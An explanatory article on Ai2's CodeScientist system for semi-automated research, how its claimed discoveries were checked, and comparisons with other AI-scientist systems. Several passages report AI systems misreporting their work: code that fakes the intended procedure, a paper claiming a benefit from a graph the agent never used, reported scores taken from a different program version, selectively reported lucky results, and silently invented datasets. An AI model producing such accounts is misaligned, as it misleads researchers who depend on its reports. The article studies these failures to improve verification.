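# CodeScientist, Ai2's 2025 system for semi-automated scientific discovery

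## What CodeScientist is and how it produces an experiment

CodeScientist is software that proposes experiments in computer science, writes and runs the code for them, and drafts a short paper on each result. This is a form of automated scientific discovery, in which software carries out several or all steps of research, from the idea to the reported result. Peter Jansen and eight colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it as open source in March 2025. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) calls the system "semi-automated" because people still make several decisions. The paper appeared that July in Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to the main annual conference on computational linguistics. Ai2 (2025) described the system in its April newsletter as a "promising next step", and Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues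 (2025), in *AstaBench*, later included a version of it, Asta CodeScientist, in the institute's suite of research agents.

CodeScientist works by prompting a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. It also studies language models, particularly their use as agents. A language-model agent repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, and reads the result. In the widely used ReAct design, the agent alternates between reasoning in text and choosing an action. Researchers often test such agents in text environments, which are simulated worlds described only in writing. In the game CookingWorld, for example, an agent has to find ingredients and prepare a meal by choosing commands. TextWorldExpress, a fast simulator, runs this game and others like it. The field suits an automated researcher because an entire experiment can be a single program.

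Jansen and colleagues had two complaints about the discovery systems of 2024 and early 2025. Most of those systems explored variants of existing human-written code or worked in similarly narrow spaces, which limited what they could find. They also produced large numbers of papers, which the systems' developers judged much as a conference judges submissions, by reading the paper and seldom the code. A few groups had inspected code, but only in limited ways, such as checking scripts for statistical analysis. A paper could therefore be accepted even if it described an experiment that the code never performed.

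### From papers to a plan

Before the system starts, a person supplies a list of papers and a library of codeblocks, which are short, human-checked code examples for common research tasks. For the main experiments, Jansen and colleagues collected 57 recent papers on agents and virtual environments. Their library held ten codeblocks, for tasks such as calling a language model, building a ReAct agent, plotting, comparing two systems statistically and loading TextWorldExpress. They wrote some of the codeblocks themselves, took some from existing documentation and generated others with a language model. The language model copies these examples into the new experiment and adapts them, since a program cannot import them like library functions. The examples also give the model details peculiar to the environment in which the code will run.

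The ideator, the part of CodeScientist that prompts a language model to propose experiments, draws on both collections:

*ideas* = Ideator(*papers*, *codeblocks*)

Each prompt contains the source text of two randomly chosen papers and summaries of the codeblocks, and asks for five ideas. CodeScientist includes the summaries because nearly everything its early ideator proposed was too complex or too open-ended to build. Often the experiment would have needed a model or benchmark that one of the papers happened to mention.

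The model returns each idea as a form with fixed fields, including the hypothesis, variables, metric, baselines (simpler systems to compare against) and a small pilot version. The longest field, meant to show whether the idea is feasible, lists every piece of code, data or software the experiment needs. For each item, the model must state whether a codeblock covers it, whether it must come from outside, or whether someone must build it, and how much effort that would take.

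A person then reads a sample of the ideas, keeps the promising ones (50, from a pool of about 2,000) and may attach two or three sentences of advice. The planner turns each chosen idea into working instructions:

*p*, *c* = Planner(*i*, *h*, *C*)

Here *i* is the idea, *h* the human comments and *C* the whole codeblock library. The output is a plan *p* and a list *c* of the codeblocks it needs. For example, if the idea is to test whether a new kind of memory improves a ReAct agent's performance on a benchmark, the plan specifies the agent's language model, the number of episodes, the baseline, the data to log and the statistical test to use.

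### Writing, running and repairing the code

The experiment builder carries out the plan:

*g*, *r*, *l* = Builder(*p*, *c*)

The builder returns code *g*, results *r* and logs *l*. A run is one independent attempt by the builder to carry out one plan. It begins with a complete first draft of the program in Python. The builder executes the draft and passes the output back to the language model, which checks whether the experiment finished properly and followed the plan. If not, the model rewrites the program and the builder executes it again. Jansen and colleagues call this cycle generate, execute and reflect. It stops when the model judges the experiment complete, or when the run reaches a limit on time, cost or number of rounds.

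The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated container that records everything the program prints or logs. Many of these experiments consist largely of calls to commercial language models. Every such call passes through a proxy that counts usage and enforces a spending limit, since a faulty loop could otherwise become expensive. The usage figures also go into the reflection prompt, where they can help reveal errors. For example, a program that was supposed to question a language model 500 times but made no calls did not run the intended experiment.

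The reflection prompt includes a warning about that kind of substitution. It states that when the model is unsure how to implement a procedure, it often writes code that only imitates it, with a fake benchmark or a fake model call. If an experiment is too slow, the model is instructed to reduce the amount of data and leave the method alone. It is also instructed not to reject correctly implemented code because the agent under test scored poorly. These instructions are meant to keep the code faithful, so that it does what the plan specified and what the written report describes. But the same language model that wrote the code also judges its faithfulness inside the loop, and a warning in a prompt is a weak safeguard against that model's errors.

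Every program has three settings, so that the model can debug it without running the full experiment. The mini-pilot uses very little data, such as two or three game episodes of 10 to 20 steps, and should finish in minutes. The pilot is meant to show whether a result looks promising, and uses perhaps 25 to 50 episodes and runs in under an hour or two. The full experiment uses all the data, including a test set that the pilots must not use. If the model finds a serious bug during the pilot, it can return to the mini-pilot until it has fixed the bug.

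The CodeScientist paper is inconsistent about what happens after the pilot. In the body, Jansen and colleagues write that the builder "automatically scales to running" the full experiment once the pilot has succeeded. The planning prompt in their appendix instead gives instructions to run the mini-pilot, then the pilot, then stop, so that a human can check the results and switch to the full experiment by hand. The debugging prompt also specifies the pilot setting, as does the one program whose planning this section follows below. Jansen and colleagues describe their experiments as quick, inexpensive estimates with few samples. The system therefore probably stopped at the pilot in the reported experiments, and the sentence in the body probably describes something it could do. This matters because, with few samples, a chance difference between two agents is easily mistaken for a real one.

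### From results to a report

If a run finishes successfully, its material goes to the reporter:

*w*, *s* = Reporter(*p*, *g*, *r*, *l*)

The first output, *w*, is a report written as a short scientific paper. The second, *s*, is a summary for people who do not have time to read every report. It records whether the results support the hypothesis, reject it or leave it undecided, and whether the experiment was faithful to the plan, deviated from it or contained errors. A yes-or-no field marks results interesting enough to deserve a researcher's attention. A language model fills in all of this after reading the plan, code, results and logs.

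One run is not much to go on. Given the same plan and the same codeblocks, the builder tends to write a different program each time, since every repair depends on what the previous version printed and small differences grow from round to round. CodeScientist therefore sends each plan through the builder five times and compares the summaries:

*m* = MetaAnalysis(*s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃*, *s₄*, *s₅*)

The model counts how many runs support the hypothesis, refute it, or are inconclusive. Jansen and colleagues class a set of results as consistent if at least four of the five runs reached the same conclusion, limited if two or fewer runs finished, and mixed otherwise. Agreement among five separately written programs gives some protection against a bug in any one of them, but less against a flaw in the plan they share.

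### In what sense this is genetic search

Jansen and colleagues describe their method as a form of genetic search over papers and codeblocks together. A standard genetic algorithm, a technique from evolutionary computing, keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a fitness score. It selects the fitter ones as parents and produces offspring by crossover (mixing two parents) and mutation (changing one). The offspring replace the old population, and the process repeats for many generations.

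*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024), which the CodeScientist paper cites, shows how a language model can perform each of these operations. Where an ordinary algorithm would swap or alter pieces of a program at random, this one sends the model a prompt and checks that the reply is well formed. In one example, the prompt contains the expression (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0) and a request to rephrase it with a given set of symbols. The model returns the mutated expression, (x0 * x1) + 1.

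CodeScientist applies the crossover and mutation steps of a genetic algorithm to research ideas. Its ideation prompt lists several ways to generate a new idea. Combining ideas from different papers corresponds to crossover. Extending an idea, filling a gap, challenging an assumption and asking what happens if an important part changes are forms of mutation. The other steps of a standard genetic algorithm are harder to find in CodeScientist.

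| Part of a genetic algorithm | Counterpart in CodeScientist |
|---|---|
| Starting population | Papers that a person has chosen |
| Selection of parents | Two papers at random, regardless of merit |
| Crossover and mutation | A language model following the recipes in the prompt |
| Fitness score | None; a person picks the ideas that look interesting and feasible |
| Repeated generations | None; chosen ideas go to the planner and do not become parents of new ones |

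The system therefore has variation but lacks the cumulative selection that makes later generations better than earlier ones in a genetic algorithm. The builder works in repeated steps, but it repairs a single program and never combines several to make a new one. The five runs of a plan do not compete or recombine either. At one point the paper uses the phrase "genetic-style search", which is more accurate.

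AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for discovering algorithms, is closer to a textbook evolutionary algorithm. *DeepCode* (2025) describes it as a system in which a language model proposes variations on a body of code, which are then rigorously evaluated. This works where a program can score a solution. Jansen and colleagues point out that scientific discovery usually has no answer key, since the result is by definition at the edge of what people know. Without an automatic measure of a good discovery, there is no fitness score, so a person has to do the selecting.

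CodeScientist varies its ideas by combining research papers with summaries of existing codeblocks. Ideas drawn from papers alone range widely, but many are impossible to build, while ideas drawn from existing code are easy to build but tend to stay close to that code. The summaries are meant to keep ideas practical without narrowing their range. They list the available components and leave the experiment's topic open.

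### One idea, from proposal to plan

The paper's appendix includes the full form for an idea named "simulation-confidence-analysis". The idea grew out of an earlier study of state prediction, in which a language model reads the current state of a text environment and an action, then predicts the next state. That study measured only how accurate the predictions were. The new idea was to have the model rate its confidence as well, on the hypothesis that confidence would correlate with accuracy and low confidence would identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. If true, this would be useful to anyone who uses a language model as a simulator.

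The ideator's draft already specified much of the experiment. GPT-4 would predict each of 200 state changes from TextWorldExpress and give a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every property that changed. The analysis would then compare the scores with the true outcomes. The draft did not specify how to judge whether a prediction was correct, which is difficult when the environment is described in prose. A prediction that the fridge is now open may be correct without matching the game's wording.

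The domain expert who reviewed the idea rated it "potentially feasible" and proposed a better metric, in which a second language model would compare the predicted observation with the real one, count the matches and differences, and produce a score between 0 and 1. The expert also wanted the predicting model to see at least the last two or three observations and actions, because it was unlikely to do the task well without context. The planner also had a separate standing instruction to use GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, throughout.

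The resulting plan uses CookingWorld with three rooms, no doors, two ingredients and two distracting items. It sets the sizes of the three stages:

| Setting | Episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-pilot | 3 | 10 |
| Pilot | 20 | 25 |
| Full experiment | 200 | 50 |

At each step, the program records the state and the action, prompts GPT-4o-mini to predict the next state with confidence scores, and gets the actual next state from the game. GPT-4o-mini then scores each property change for accuracy from 0 to 1. For each episode, the program calculates the correlation between confidence and accuracy. It also draws a curve showing how well a confidence threshold separates good predictions from bad ones, and tests significance with bootstrap resampling, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling the collected data. The last instruction is to run the mini-pilot, then the pilot,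 and stop.

The plan includes both of the expert's suggestions in slightly altered form. The expert had in mind one score for each predicted state, but the plan has one for each property. Because of the instruction to save money, the same model makes the predictions and grades them. Oddly, the plan's success criteria include finding "meaningful correlation patterns" in the pilot, which makes the hoped-for result part of the definition of a successful experiment. Under the reflection prompt's rule, by contrast, only a correct implementation counts.

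### Where people step in

People take part at five points, and the expert's comment on the confidence study is an example of the fourth. Jansen and colleagues tried an early version without human help and found that it repeated ideas, failed more often in debugging and produced less convincing results.

The first point is the choice of papers, which determines the research area that ideas can come from. The second is preparing the codeblocks. A language model drafted many of them, but a person had to correct them before they would run in the sandbox. Jansen has since gone furthest towards automating this step. *CODEDISTILLER* (Jansen, Hassan and Narasimha, 2026) describes software that turns public code repositories into working examples. In a test on 250 materials science repositories, the software produced correct examples for about 74% with the best of three models, by an estimate based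 on an expert's checks. With the weakest model, it reported success on 62%, but the estimate from the expert's checks was 26%, so a person still needs to check the examples.

The third is selecting ideas. Many of the ideator's proposals were near-copies of the type "apply method X to benchmark Y", and an automatic filter for similar wording still let duplicates through. The expert then adds brief comments, often about measurement. The expert repeatedly had to point out that most agents never finish a task in these games, so counting finished tasks would show nothing. The experiment should instead use the game's score for partial progress.

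After that, the system plans, codes and reports on its own until the fifth point, where a person validates the results. That person checks the code and logs as well as the report, because a fluent report can describe a procedure that the code doesn't include.

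## How the claimed discoveries were checked and how many held up

Jansen and colleagues ran CodeScientist on 50 ideas and then tried to refute the 19 discoveries it reported. Three outside researchers read the generated papers and accepted 13. One of the authors then inspected the code and repeated experiments with more data, and 6 remained.

### The trial and what it cost

The trial drew on the 57 papers and ten codeblocks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as the base model behind the system. The model under study in the experiments was usually GPT-4o-mini. From the pool of about 2,000 ideas, a domain expert had picked 50 that looked feasible, differed enough from one another and had no obvious flaw in method. Five runs of each made 250 in total, and fewer than half finished:

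| Outcome | Share of the 250 runs |
|---|---|
| Completed | 41% |
| Reached the limit of 25 debugging rounds | 32% |
| Reached the six-hour time limit | 18% |
| Program too long for the model to write out | 9% |

No run reached the $10 spending limit. "Completed" means only that the language model in the loop classified the experiment as finished and faithful to the plan.

The failures also weakened the comparison across each idea's five runs. If a real comparison needs at least three finished runs per idea, the roughly 102 runs that finished could cover no more than 34 of the 50 ideas. At least 16 ideas therefore fell into the class that Jansen and colleagues call "limited".

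An average run went through 15.8 rounds of debugging, took 131 minutes and cost $4.23. All 250 runs cost about $1,060, or $176 for each of the six surviving findings. Machine time came to about 91 hours per finding, although runs can proceed in parallel.

The $176 excludes the cost of generating the ideas, the larger repeat experiments and, most importantly, human labour. People helped before the runs began, and reviewers then read 19 papers. One reviewer also searched programs averaging 506 lines for errors that Jansen and colleagues describe as "difficult and laborious to detect". The machine cost was only about $56 per flagged discovery, so half a day of an expert's time on each would have cost more.

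### How a result came to be flagged

An idea reached the reviewers if the language model marked the result of at least one of its five runs as interesting. The model was told to consider whether the experiment worked, whether the results were unexpected, and whether the new system differed significantly from its baseline. The standard was low, and in a small experiment a difference "trending towards significance" was enough.

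A low bar is reasonable when a person will check the results, but it lets in chance findings. If a new agent is no better than the old one and the statistical test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with two finished runs and about 23% with five. Counting near misses as positive results raises it further. The small samples can also hide all but the largest real effects. The reviews covered only the 19 flagged ideas, so the trial doesn't show how many of the other 31 produced sound results.

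### The two reviews

For the external review, Jansen and colleagues recruited three research scientists in natural language processing who had published on agents and virtual environments. These reviewers saw the generated papers but not the code, and graded each paper on two four-point scales:

| Grade | Soundness | Novelty | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clearly sound | Highly novel | Pass |
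| B | Likely sound, assuming faithful execution | Incremental, significant variation | Pass |
| C | Minor concerns that leave the conclusions intact | Incremental, minor variation | Pass |
| D | Unsound | Not novel, exists in exact form | Fail |

A discovery passed external review if at least two of the three reviewers gave it a pass for soundness and for novelty. The published averages do not show whether the same two reviewers had to approve both. This affects one surviving finding, a graph-based agent for the game DiscoveryWorld, which received two passes out of three on each scale, so only one reviewer may have considered it both sound and novel.

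A single domain expert, one of the paper's authors, carried out the internal review. The expert read the code and logs, tried to replicate each result with more samples, and could veto discoveries that the outside reviewers had accepted. An author has some interest in seeing discoveries survive, and a second inspector would have made the result more convincing. But the author could only remove discoveries from the list, not restore any. The author also disregarded breaches of good practice that seemed unlikely to change a result, such as testing a method on training data when it had learned nothing from that data.

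External review reduced the 19 flagged discoveries to 13 (68%), and the internal reviewer vetoed 7 of those, leaving 6. The total of 13 rejections is a count of rows in the paper's table of discoveries, because the paper's stated totals disagree. The table's caption gives 11 rejections, while the text gives 13 but lists reasons for only 12: six for overly simple baselines or models, three for failed replications, two for major code errors and one for a report with too little detail. The missing case is probably a study of metaphors, which the internal reviewer faulted for its unclear purpose.

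### The seven vetoes

| Claimed discovery | Passes for soundness | Passes for novelty | Reason for the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graph of social relationships does not help an agent manage them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Benchmark too simple, few samples, untested scoring method |
| A planning agent beats ReAct in CookingWorld | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
| A ReAct agent with a map of locations beats plain ReAct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
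| A ReAct agent with a record of which actions raised its score beats plain ReAct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
| An agent applies action sequences learned in training | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Partly hard-coded, partly a reinvention of a known model |
| An agent that verifies its graph beats one that does not | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Neither agent used the graph |
| An agent that predicts what objects can be used for beats random actions | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Baseline too simple |

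The three effects that did not hold up each involved a modified agent that seemed to outperform ReAct, and all three were plausible. Before the experiment on maps of locations, the expert had commented that "you'd expect this to work". Testing plausible ideas on small samples and flagging any with even one promising run is likely to produce false positives.

The study of social relationships failed for a different reason. It reported that the graph gave no advantage, but its test was too easy to show whether a graph would help in a harder one. Before the run, the expert had commented that the interactions needed to be "reasonably complex" and that the plan lacked a clear measure of performance, but the experiment went ahead with both problems. The planner receives expert comments as text, and nothing later in the pipeline guarantees that the finished program follows them.

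The internal reviewer rejected a claim about an agent that was supposed to build a graph of its surroundings, verify it and use it to choose actions. The generated paper reported that this agent outperformed one without the verification step. The reviewer read the code and found that the agent built the graph but never used it. Both agents picked their actions at random, so the graph could not have caused any difference between their scores. The builder's own prompt warns against this kind of substitution, but the language model that checked the run accepted it.

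Jansen and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to find because most of what the report describes usually exists in the program in some form, and the error may be in only one or a few lines. In this case, the code did extract facts from the game's text and check them. On a second look, the language model confirmed only about 80% of the facts it had extracted. This secondary result appears to hold, but the team did not count it among the six findings.

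### What the outside reviewers could and could not see

All three outside reviewers passed eight of the 19 discoveries on both scales, but the internal reviewer vetoed four of these. Another five passed external review with at least one dissenting vote, and two of them survived internal review. Discoveries with unanimous approval held up slightly more often than those with a split vote, but the numbers are too small to show a difference.

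The outside reviewers' lack of access to the code explains why they missed some of the faults behind the vetoes, but not all of them. Three of the four vetoed discoveries with perfect scores failed when the internal reviewer repeated the experiment. Reading the code might have revealed nothing wrong with them, since a correct program can produce a lucky result. Other faults, such as the comparison with random actions, were in principle visible from the paper. The unused graph is the clearest example of a fault that could be found only by reading the code. Jansen and colleagues write that an "internal code review" rejected more than half of the potential discoveries. That is correct, at 7 out of 13, only if "code review" includes the repeat experiments.

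Still, the outside reviewers could give a paper the second-highest soundness grade by assuming that the code did what the paper described, and in machine-written research that assumption is often the weakest part. Work on other systems also suggests that access to code helps reviewers catch problems. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that an automated auditor identified flawed projects with 51% accuracy from the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and with 74% accuracy when it also had the logs and code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found that average scores for 117 agent-written papers fell when reviewers could inspect the code and logs, although different AI reviewers produced the two sets of scores.

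### The six external rejections

The outside reviewers rejected six discoveries, all for soundness. Every flagged discovery received at least two passes for novelty, so none was rejected for lack of it. The novelty standard was easy to meet because a minor variation on existing work was enough to pass.

The internal reviewer, who also commented on these papers, gave the reasons below. Three of the papers compared a new agent with one that acts at random. One agent relied on WordNet, a database of word meanings, another kept track of its goals, and the last specialised in objects inside containers. Beating a random agent is weak evidence that any of these features helps. The goal-tracking agent, for instance, was a ReAct agent with goal tracking added, and plain ReAct might have beaten the random baseline just as easily.

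CodeScientist's planning prompt may have encouraged the use of weak baselines. It recommends comparing a modified method with the original, which the goal-tracking experiment did not do. But for a method built from scratch, it suggests "a simple method that is easy to beat", such as a random baseline. The outside reviewers also treated this fault inconsistently. Two of the three considered the agent that predicted uses for objects sound, even though it had the same weak baseline.

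The other three rejections had little in common:

- A study found that environments built from templates were as good as manually built ones, but the program contained hard-coded versions of both, which settled the result in advance.
- A study of metaphorical relationships between objects had no clear purpose.
- A report on a new measure of similarity between texts and graphs gave too little detail for anyone to judge it.

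### What the success rates measure

Six of the 19 flagged discoveries (32%) held up when checked, a rate that indicates how far a person can trust the flag. Those six came from 50 ideas, a yield of 12%. An expert had selected the ideas and improved most of them with comments, and the system attempted each one five times. A researcher who used the system in the same way might expect a rate closer to 12%.

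The system tested only 50 of the 2,000 ideas, so its six verified discoveries don't give a success rate for the full set. The expert read only a sample and stopped after finding 50 suitable ideas, so some of the unread ones might also have worked. Jansen and colleagues therefore say they cannot estimate what proportion of the ideator's output would lead to a verified discovery.

Even the valid rates rest on few cases. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula performs badly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 data points. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and *How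 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for pass-or-fail data. Its formula is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The results are wide:

| Count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 19 flagged discoveries | 32% | 15–54% |
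| 6 of 50 selected ideas | 12% | 6–24% |
| 2 of 100 ideas in a fully automatic pilot | 2% | 1–7% |

These intervals account only for chance and treat the ideas as independent. They do not account for reviewers' mistakes or for the possibility that another expert would have chosen a different 50 ideas.

### Trials with less human help

The last row of the table comes from a pilot in which CodeScientist generated and tested 100 ideas without human input. Two of the results appeared to pass an internal review. Jansen and colleagues cite this 2% rate as their reason for having a person select the ideas in the main trial.

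The gap between 2% and 12% is probably not just luck. If the two underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. But the cause of the gap is unclear, because the pilot lacked both the selection of ideas and the expert comments, and it apparently used an earlier version of the software. Many of the pilot's 100 ideas were also near-duplicates, so it had fewer than 100 separate chances to succeed. Selection also raises the success rate almost by definition, since it removes weak ideas from the total. The pilot's lack of external review probably made little difference, because in the main trial the internal reviewer found fault with every discovery that the outside reviewers rejected.

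In another test, Jansen and colleagues reran the 50 selected ideas without the expert's comments, and four of the same six findings appeared again. They describe this as a reduction of about a third but caution that it may be natural variation. That caution is justified because the six were picked for having succeeded the first time and the builder writes different code on every run, so even a rerun with the comments might have failed to reproduce one or two. Jansen and colleagues report no such rerun. One of the six ideas, on whether simpler descriptions of a game's state are easier to predict, had no expert comment to remove.

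Jansen and colleagues say that a test large enough to settle the matter would be too expensive, and a rough calculation supports them. If removing the comments really lowers the yield from 12% to 8%, an experiment would need about 880 ideas with comments and 880 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five runs per idea, the computing would cost about $37,000. If the system flagged ideas at the same rate as before, people would have to check nearly 670 claimed discoveries by hand.

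## CodeScientist in the debate about automating science

Shortly before Ai2 released CodeScientist, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper written by its own research system, the AI Scientist, had passed peer review at a workshop. The systems were similar, but their makers offered different evidence that they worked. Sakana cited the reviewers' scores, while Jansen and colleagues tried to refute 19 of CodeScientist's results and cited the six that held up. Researchers still disagree about which kind of evidence is better, how much of the work people should do, and whether more computing power would lead to more important findings.

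### What counts as evidence of a discovery

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe Sakana's test in full. They gave the system the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and submitted three of the resulting papers with the organisers' consent. The workshop's reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers they were reviewing, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as planned.

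One strength of this evidence is that the reviewers had no stake in the system and treated its papers like any others, whereas the check that removed seven of CodeScientist's discoveries depended on one of the system's authors. The reviewers could also judge whether a question was worth asking, which inspecting code cannot establish.

But the bar was low, since the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, it would on average have accepted about two of three ordinary submissions, and it accepted one of Sakana's three. The team's own reviewers concluded that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a narrower claim than autonomous discovery: the system automates much of the work of producing machine learning papers and can reach workshop level in a restricted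 setting.

Jansen and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging papers without their code. Conferences seldom require reviewers to read code, partly because it takes a long time and partly because they assume that authors are competent and acting in good faith. That assumption fails for a language model that may run a simpler procedure than the one it reports.

Sakana's team also checked that the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors before choosing the three papers. The two projects therefore differ more in what they present as the result than in what they checked. CodeScientist's counts of 19, 13 and 6 show how many candidates were lost at each stage, which a paper's acceptance doesn't reveal.

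Judging research by the paper alone is riskier when software does the reviewing. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, it approved 52% of rejected papers, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) adds that current AI reviewers could not notice if a system had fabricated all of its ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes.

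Audits that look beyond the papers themselves have repeatedly found such faults. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version, coding errors kept five of 12 ideas from running. One experiment that did run was supposed to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but the program left it at 2 throughout. Luo and colleagues tested the second version and another system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented task that could not have been in either system's training data. Neither system trained its models on the test data, but both favoured experiments with good test scores when choosing what to report, which rewards lucky results. Both also sometimes made up a dataset, or used only part of one, without mentioning it in the paper.

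In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a larger audit from Google. They had five systems, all using the same language model, write 15 papers each on five optimisation problems in computing. They reran the submitted programs to check the papers' scores, except for one problem whose scores depend on the hardware. A language model then judged whether each paper's method matched its code.

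| System | Reported score reproduced | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | Not comparable |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Four of the AI Scientist-v2's seven failures occurred because the component that wrote the paper had access to results from several versions of the program and reported the score of a version other than the one submitted. One paper gave a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79.

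The table's scores warrant some caution. Google's researchers built ScientistOne around the kinds of checks it then passed, and one of them, Bhavana Dalvi Mishra, is also an author of CodeScientist. They had to rewrite much of the AI Scientist-v2's instructions to fit the benchmark, and they advise against comparing it with the other systems on method. Some of AutoResearchClaw's wrong scores came from missing files or random variation. Even so, ScientistOne's only mismatch resembles that of the CodeScientist agent that never used its graph. ScientistOne's generated paper described a search guided by a language model, but the program never called one.

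Outsiders often cannot repeat such checks. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, 83% of systems release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records needed for an independent rerun.

In mathematics, a proof checker certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but an experiment's code can run without errors and still not test what its report claims. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that asking more AI systems for an opinion does not solve this problem, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

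It is not unusual for most flagged results to fail. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a partly automated search through 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct, or 32%, the same share as CodeScientist's six of 19. Only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. When so many results fail, researchers have to inspect the code and repeat the experiment before judging a result's importance. Peer review is then the better way to decide whether a sound result matters.

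### How much people should do

An expert chose and improved the ideas in CodeScientist's main trial, while only 2% of the ideas in the fully automatic pilot succeeded. A sceptic can conclude that the expert did the hardest part of the research, recognising questions that are worth asking and possible to answer.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers a scale from level 0, where AI is an ordinary tool, to level 5, where it chooses important problems and pursues them without human help. CodeScientist falls below level 4. It fits the paper's description of systems that propose hypotheses or experiments but need "substantial human selection, information transfer or approval". A level 4 system would carry out a whole research programme within a broad field that people had defined.

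Jansen and colleagues reply that they selected ideas to save money. Sakana's team also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports that its researchers chose three ideas from 40. Lu and colleagues also cite cost in defending the filtering, writing that without it the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost.

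That defence is partly correct, since picking an idea does not improve it. But selection mainly saves expert labour, which a larger computing budget cannot replace. Running all 2,000 of CodeScientist's ideas five times each would cost about $42,000, which a research institute could afford. If the system flagged results as often as it did in the trial, people would then have to inspect about 760 claimed discoveries. At the pilot's success rate, about 40 of them would hold up, and many of those would probably be near-duplicates. The defence also doesn't cover the expert's comments, which changed the experiments themselves.

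Jansen and colleagues also expect better models to reduce the need for human help, as idea generators become more varied and models learn each field's research methods. A later project has automated part of the selection. *HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal generator that several of CodeScientist's authors helped to build. The team trained a small language model on records of CodeScientist runs to predict which of two proposals would run successfully. It chose correctly in 81% of 186 test pairs, compared with 52% before training. The small model and the larger model that supplied its training examples also compared proposals on separate criteria. They agreed 80% of the time on which proposal was more likely to run, but only 55% of the time on which was more interesting. Software may therefore take over judging whether research is feasible well before it takes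 over judging whether the research is worth doing.

Sakana's later work involved people more, at least in the result that outsiders have reviewed. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the AI Scientist that can run alone or under human direction. A development version helped produce a paper that ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted as a talk. The paper's three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

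Human researchers steered that paper from beginning to end. They chose the topic, error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. They also chose the benchmarks and set rules for a valid experiment, including one that barred the software from using backpropagation in a hidden form. Within those rules, the software proposed variants, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the paper. Partway through, the researchers applied the best variant to a new kind of task, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At the end, they checked the code against the hypotheses and removed citations that did not support the text.

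Lange and colleagues call the human edits limited. Before submission, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. The edits were limited in length, but length is a poor measure of an edit's importance. The draft stated that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on some tasks, although the results were comparable. The researchers added statistical analysis and changed the claim to say that the two performed on par. Without this change of a few words, the paper would have reported an improvement that the evidence did not support.

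The ALIFE paper is therefore evidence for a partnership between researchers and software. The Agentic Scientist has also written papers without such steering, but an automated reviewer scored them, and Lange and colleagues caution that the scores do not establish scientific correctness. In CodeScientist's trial, people intervened before and after the runs but not during them, so in that respect it came closer to autonomous research than the ALIFE project, which had the more prestigious outcome.

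It is harder to establish whether human steering improves the science. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that predicted the effects of protein variants better than all but one of 106 reference methods when scientists steered it. It also outperformed autonomous agents, but they used different models and budgets, so the steering may not explain the difference. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a controlled study in which quality was highest when people and AI collaborated and fell under full automation. In response to the objection that oversight will become a formality as systems improve, the paper argues that the human role will shrink unevenly and that, for now, human judgement is needed where models are weakest.

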